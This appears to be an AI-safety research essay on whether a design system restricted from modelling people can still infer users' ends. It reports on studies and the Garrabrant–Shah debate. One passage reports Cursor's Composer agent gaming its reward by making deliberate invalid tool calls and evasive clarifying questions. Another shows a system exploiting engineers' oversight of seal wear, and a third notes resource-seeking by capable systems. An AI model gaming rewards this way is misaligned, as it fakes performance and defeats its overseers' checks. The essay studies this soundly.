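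Names in software are especially informative about what a program is for. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced the names in programs without changing what the programs did, then asked language models to summarise the code. GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper program with its original names and explained how a player wins, but once the names were replaced, it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game. Across a set of programs with descriptive names, the scores GPT-4o gave its own summaries of whole classes (larger units of code) fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100 when the names were replaced. Three other models' scores fell by between 11 and 20 points.

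Removing names does much less to hide the purpose of code that solves a textbook problem. On programming contest solutions, whose variables mostly have names like "n" and "s", GPT-4o's score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. The models could still tell that one function turned a string into a palindrome, because its steps make that clear. They could work this out without learning why anyone wanted a palindrome.

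Newer models still rely heavily on names. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading names often pushed models towards the meaning the name suggested, even when the code did something else. Names can therefore make purpose easy to infer, but they can also lead to the wrong inference.

A system without human language couldn't interpret "patrol", but it could detect that the string keeps appearing beside orders for shock-resistant pumps and use it as a tag. It could use dates in the same way. If research teams order before each summer's fieldwork and navies order before the end of the budget year, the system can learn two seasonal patterns without any concept of fieldwork or budgets.

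Even the order of the offers can reveal what someone chose. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained language models to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. In one experiment on choices between earlier and later rewards, each offer depended on the previous answer, and shuffling the rounds changed the models' predictions, as it should. Shuffling made almost no difference in an experiment with independent rounds. Similarly, if a design system offers a quieter pump after every rejection, someone could reconstruct many of the decisions from the offers even if the decisions were deleted from the log.

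Developers can strip names, round off dates and make users fill in a standard form. The request itself is harder to sanitise because it has to specify what to design. If a navy asks for a pump that fits naval pipe fittings, a form that records only the dimensions of the fittings will still identify the customer as a navy.

### Unlabelled variables and concepts of ends

Suppose half the projects in a pump supplier's records are for patrol boats, and these accept 90% of shock-resistant designs. The other half are for research vessels and accept 10%. A system that uses only the overall average will always predict a 50% chance of acceptance. A better predictor keeps track of which group a project probably belongs to. After one acceptance, the chance that the project accepts the next shock-resistant design is

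0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%,

and after three acceptances it is about 90%. Training for accurate predictions therefore favours a system with an internal variable that separates the two groups. We might call the patrol group "projects of type 2", though nothing in the system would need a name for it.

In this example the variable matches the end almost perfectly, but it isn't a concept of patrolling. A person who learns that the boat is for patrols can infer that the crew may come under fire, that the buyer answers to a government and that a peace treaty might cancel the order. A system that knows only that a project is of type 2 can infer that another shock-resistant pump will probably be accepted. It can't tell whether type 2 reflects a purpose, a safety regulation or one purchasing manager's taste, and its predictions would be the same in each case.

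The difference matters most when something new happens. If the navy converts its boats for rescue work, a person can predict which requirements will change, but the system will keep predicting type 2 behaviour until the decisions change. So the premise that a restricted system lacks concepts for ends can be true even when the system has a variable that separates people by their ends.

Experiments show that language models can connect such a variable to facts from their earlier training. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5, or trained it further, on a narrow set of data that included distances between known cities and "City 50337", which was really Paris. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and no document gave the city's identity. Afterwards, the models named such hidden cities correctly 56% of the time on average. They also assigned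 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

A system trained only on distances could also infer City 50337's location as a point on a sphere. It couldn't infer that the place is called Paris or what people eat there, because the distances don't contain that information. GPT-3.5 had already learned those facts from human writing, so the fine-tuning only had to supply the location.

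The name "City 50337" may have helped the models by giving them something to attach the location to. To check whether models need such a label, Treutlein and colleagues trained them on the outputs of two unnamed arithmetic functions, mixed together with no hint that there were two. The models reproduced the mixture almost perfectly, but they did poorly when asked to identify the functions, though better than the baseline.

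In another task, the models predicted tosses of biased coins. It takes at least 122 tosses to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. In 22 of 24 cases, Treutlein and colleagues could tell which coin a model had been trained on by comparing the probabilities it gave for the coin's bias. Evidence from many training examples can therefore add up inside a model, as it does for an observer of a long adoption record.

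Later studies found broader effects. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that could report "I am risky" after fine-tuning on choices that always took the risky option. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that learned to give nineteenth-century names for birds and then behaved in general as if it were living in that century. A list of bird names is about as narrow and technical as a list of pumps. The list could have this effect because the model already had a concept of the nineteenth century for it to activate. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies the same kind of step, in which a model uses facts from earlier training to explain later data.

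It therefore matters when the restriction begins. If a company fine-tunes a general-purpose model on pump records, the model may connect shock-resistant pumps with navies even though the records never mention navies. A model trained from the start on physics, like the beam-theory model Mini-Enedina, has learned nothing about navies that it could connect with the pumps. These experiments don't show what a much more capable physics-only system would do, since every model in them had learned from human text. Such a system might form a general concept of an agent that wants things, perhaps because physics training includes control systems that pursue targets. It would still have to learn a navy's particular ends from something other than pumps.

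### Whether prediction requires ends

A system may be able to predict adoptions well without ever discovering why people adopt things. Similarly, Kepler could predict where planets would be by fitting ellipses to their orbits, long before Newton explained the ellipses by gravity.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether an AI that learned to predict orbits would also learn the law behind them. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits accurately even in systems it hadn't encountered. They then fine-tuned it on a small sample of the forces acting on the planets, to see whether its predictions of the other forces would follow Newton's law. The forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law that changed depending on which solar systems they tested.

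An even closer parallel to adoptions comes from the board game Othello. Models trained on sequences of moves tended to treat positions alike when the same moves were legal next, even if the boards differed. A predictor of adoptions could treat a research vessel and a patrol boat alike because their teams will accept the same pumps next.

However, this shallowness depends on how developers build the model. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) studied the same planetary problem. The original model had sorted each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so it had to learn which positions were close together. They gave their model continuous coordinates instead, and added noise in training so that small errors wouldn't build up. The new model fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also let it use only the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a whole curve and instead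 learned to represent Newtonian forces.

None of the three changes gave the model any information about gravity. A developer of a pump system might therefore make a harmless-looking change, such as shortening its memory, and end up with a system that represents different things. The comparison is limited, though, because a planet's position, which the model was given, determines the force on it, while the builders' choice of pumps doesn't determine what their boat is for. If two purposes lead to the same choices, no improvement in the system's design could recover the builders' purpose from those choices.

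For human choices, the best evidence comes from Oh and Gobet. They fine-tuned language models on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments, then removed parts of the description of each experiment to find out what the predictions depended on. Their scale runs from 1, for predictions as good as those with the full description, to 0, for guessing:

| What the models received | Score |
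|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the task instructions | 0.84 |
| Past choices, with the options and outcomes replaced by vague placeholders | −0.12 |
| Past choices alone | −0.26 |

The models could predict choices quite well without the instructions, which explain what participants are supposed to achieve, but they needed the content of the options and the results of earlier choices. For pumps, this would mean that a predictor needs information about noise levels and prices much more than information about what the boat is for.

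The result supports the premise less than it seems to. The models had trained on other people doing the same experiments with the instructions included, so they may have recognised the task from the options. The participants in an experiment also share the same instructions, so the ablation can't show how much worse a predictor would do if different people chose among the same options for different ends.

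The models' size also mattered much more outside the experiments they had trained on. Among eight comparable models, the average prediction error varied by only 0.028 nats on familiar experiments but by 0.244 on new ones. A shallow summary may be enough to predict the next choice of a familiar kind, but new conditions require something else. Representing more of the pump team's plan lowers training error for a system judged on how well it anticipates the team's response to a change, such as moving the microphones, but not for a system that only designs pumps under stable conditions.

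### Readers with more knowledge

A restricted system may never interpret its own type 2 variable, but others can. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025), for example, calculated a vector for each of 6,040 people using only their film ratings, about a million in total. The vectors were nonetheless associated with gender and age.

Anyone who has a few labelled examples can exploit such associations. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) describes earlier work that inferred people's gender from their ratings after a small set of users had disclosed theirs. A pump supplier that knows what ten boats are for could likewise check which of them its system puts in type 2, then make a good guess about the purpose of hundreds of others. The paper also describes methods that match rating patterns across different kinds of products to find records from the same person.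 If that works for engineering teams, someone reading the records could link an anonymous pump record to one that names the buyer.

The data-processing inequality limits these readers too, unless they have another source of information about this team. But a trained system may make their work easier, because it has condensed a thousand decisions into one variable. Deleting the log after training would therefore not undo the disclosure if the supplier keeps the trained system.

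### Training on acceptance alone

Commercial coding tools can improve by training on which suggestions people accept, without being told why people accept them. Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, was trained with a reward that has no term for the programmer's purpose, yet the training raised the share of suggestions that users accepted.

Jackson and colleagues got this result with a policy gradient method. The model behaves somewhat randomly, Cursor records which suggestions users accept, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The method needs fresh decisions from users of the current model, so Cursor releases a new version and gathers data on it in 1.5 to 2 hours. The full reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for chances to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code, but it is still based only on the suggestions and what users did with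 them.

This shows that developers can optimise for acceptance without writing down a model of purpose, but Tab may still have one. Tab works in the user's code, where the names alone may reveal what a program is for, and training will strengthen any internal estimate of purpose that helps predict acceptance. A pump system trained from scratch on physics could learn from the same kind of reward, but it would have much less information about purpose to start from.

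Composer, Cursor's coding agent, also improved with this kind of training. Jackson and colleagues describe a comparison on real users in which the trained version's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often. An edit that survives fits the user's larger plan to some extent, so we can infer a little more about that plan from survival than from acceptance.

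Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties. One, described earlier, was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The other was to make invalid tool calls, such as malformed commands to read a file. At first, the developers discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make them on tasks where it was likely to fail and avoided the penalty for failing. The developers fixed this by treating invalid calls as failures.

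A simple calculation shows why asking paid off. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad edit earns −1 and a question earns 0. If an edit is good with probability q, its expected reward is

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1,

which is below zero whenever q is less than one half. Asking a question is then always the better choice on hard tasks, whether or not the answer would help.

A system normally asks clarifying questions to find out what a user is trying to do. Here it used them to escape a penalty, which a system could learn to do from the reward without representing anyone's purpose. A shallow model of users therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The developers caught the problem in both cases, and they argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when the users are real than on a simulated benchmark, which seems right for tricks that users notice.

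Two of Cursor's plans would give the system more to infer from. As agents take on longer tasks, users will judge finished results instead of single edits, which reveals more about what those users are planning. Cursor is also exploring versions adapted to particular organisations. Training on one organisation's decisions would directly teach the system how that organisation differs from others, and some of those differences may come from its ends.

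### What shallow inference buys

The main benefit Kumar and Garrabrant hoped for was an independent audit, but a system can know nothing about its users' ends and still learn a lot about their mistakes.

The pump team's engineers tend to overlook wear in the seals. Suppose good seals raise the price by $400, which lowers the chance that the engineers accept a design from 55% to 50%. Under Tab's simplified reward, the expected reward is the chance of acceptance minus 0.25, so a pump with good seals averages 0.25 and a pump with cheap ones averages 0.30. Training will favour cheap seals. The system can learn this shallow fact about which designs get accepted without knowing what an engineer is or why one didn't check the seals. The audit then loses its independence on seal wear, where it was already weakest.

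To keep the benefit, developers would have to keep both human writing and adoptions out of the system's training. They could score designs in a simulation that includes seal wear, and use the engineers only as a check at the end. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggests that modelling people should be done very well if it is a good idea, and not at all if it is a bad one. A restricted system trained on adoptions does neither, because it models the engineers' approval well enough to exploit its flaws but has no model of what that approval was supposed to protect.

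In a February 2021 discussion with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, Garrabrant said that the original case for avoiding human models had left out the strongest reason. He thought overseers who inspect a system's internal workings might one day be able to tell whether it is thinking about physics or about people, but he was much less hopeful that they could tell whether it is modeling people to help them or to manipulate them. Overseers would therefore have a better chance of detecting violations of a ban on all thinking about people than of a ban on manipulation alone.

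An unlabelled variable makes it harder to tell whether a system is thinking about people. The type 2 category reflects a fact about buyers, so an inspector would have to decide whether a system that tracks it is thinking about people. Garrabrant suggested looking for something like mutual information between a system's internals and humans, though he thought the right concept didn't exist yet. A test based on ordinary mutual information would flag the type 2 variable even in a system with no concept of a person.

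Shah preferred to think of human modelling as a matter of degree, and argued that the degree depends mainly on the task. A physics system needs little information about people, regardless of who gives it feedback, while a marketing system needs a lot. Garrabrant replied that many safety methods have people judge how a system reached its answer as well as the answer itself, and that these judgments carry information about the people making them. Shah accepted this. He guessed, with an admittedly invented number, that feedback on the process might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten but increase it by perhaps 1% in a marketing system.

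Two safety measures conflict here. Feedback on a system's reasoning could catch a pump design that has the right noise level but rests on a bad argument. That feedback would also teach the system what its overseers find convincing. A system judged only on measured results would learn less about its overseers, but its reasoning might develop in ways that nobody understands. Garrabrant compared this second approach to running an evolution, and agreed that it carries a serious risk of its own.

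### What it costs

A system that knows only the criteria can't tell when a requested means will fail to achieve its end. Suppose the team wants better whale recordings and asks for a quieter pump. At the microphones, the pump contributes 50 decibels and the propeller 70. Decibels add on a logarithmic scale, so the total is

10 log₁₀(10⁷ + 10⁵) ≈ 70.04 decibels.

Removing the pump would lower this by 0.04 decibels, which no one would hear. A consultant who knew about the recordings would tell the team to replace the propeller. The pump system will keep offering quieter and more expensive pumps, the team may keep adopting them, and each adoption will look like a success.

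Shah had described the general problem in an earlier reply to Kumar and Garrabrant. He argued that an AI could behave in an enormous number of ways, and that each bit of information about what people want rules out half of them. The most useful systems would be those that can take in the most bits and interpret them correctly, so limiting what a system may learn about people also limits its usefulness. He expected restricted systems to lose out to less restricted ones unless the leading developers could accept lower performance.

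One reply is that users can supply many of those bits as technical requirements. If the team asks for less noise at the microphones instead of a quieter pump, a system that covers propellers and acoustics can find the mistake without knowing that anyone wants to hear whales. The team has moved its request one step along the plan, but the request is still about physics. The restriction has no downside in this case, provided the team knows which step to describe and the system's domain is wide enough to include it.

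An AI restricted in this way still can't notice some mistakes. The biologists might get better data by borrowing another institute's recordings, or the person paying for the boat might care about a promotion that the recordings won't bring. To notice either, the AI would need knowledge of institutions or of what people want, and the developers left that out. Users must find such mistakes themselves or ask someone else.

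Garrabrant and Shah also disagreed about how likely the approach was to work. Garrabrant gave a moderate probability to the claim that very capable systems are significantly easier to align if they don't model people, and a small but not negligible one to the claim that such systems could be enough to avert catastrophe. He thought this justified far more research on them, since he wasn't satisfied with any of the alternatives. Shah thought an approach based on human feedback was more than a hundred times as likely to work. He pointed out that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, already did excellent science without modelling people, but he doubted that an AI could reason well about science in general without learning from humans.

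Shah agreed that a science-only AI might well be the safer choice for systems somewhat more capable than people, because it would need to understand its overseers to deceive them. He thought the opposite about vastly more capable systems. If such a system had goals, it might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world, including people. It could learn about them quickly, and nobody would have trained it to care about what they want. Garrabrant didn't want to rely on science-only systems forever either, because human values have to shape the future at some point, and a system that knows nothing about those values can't help with that.
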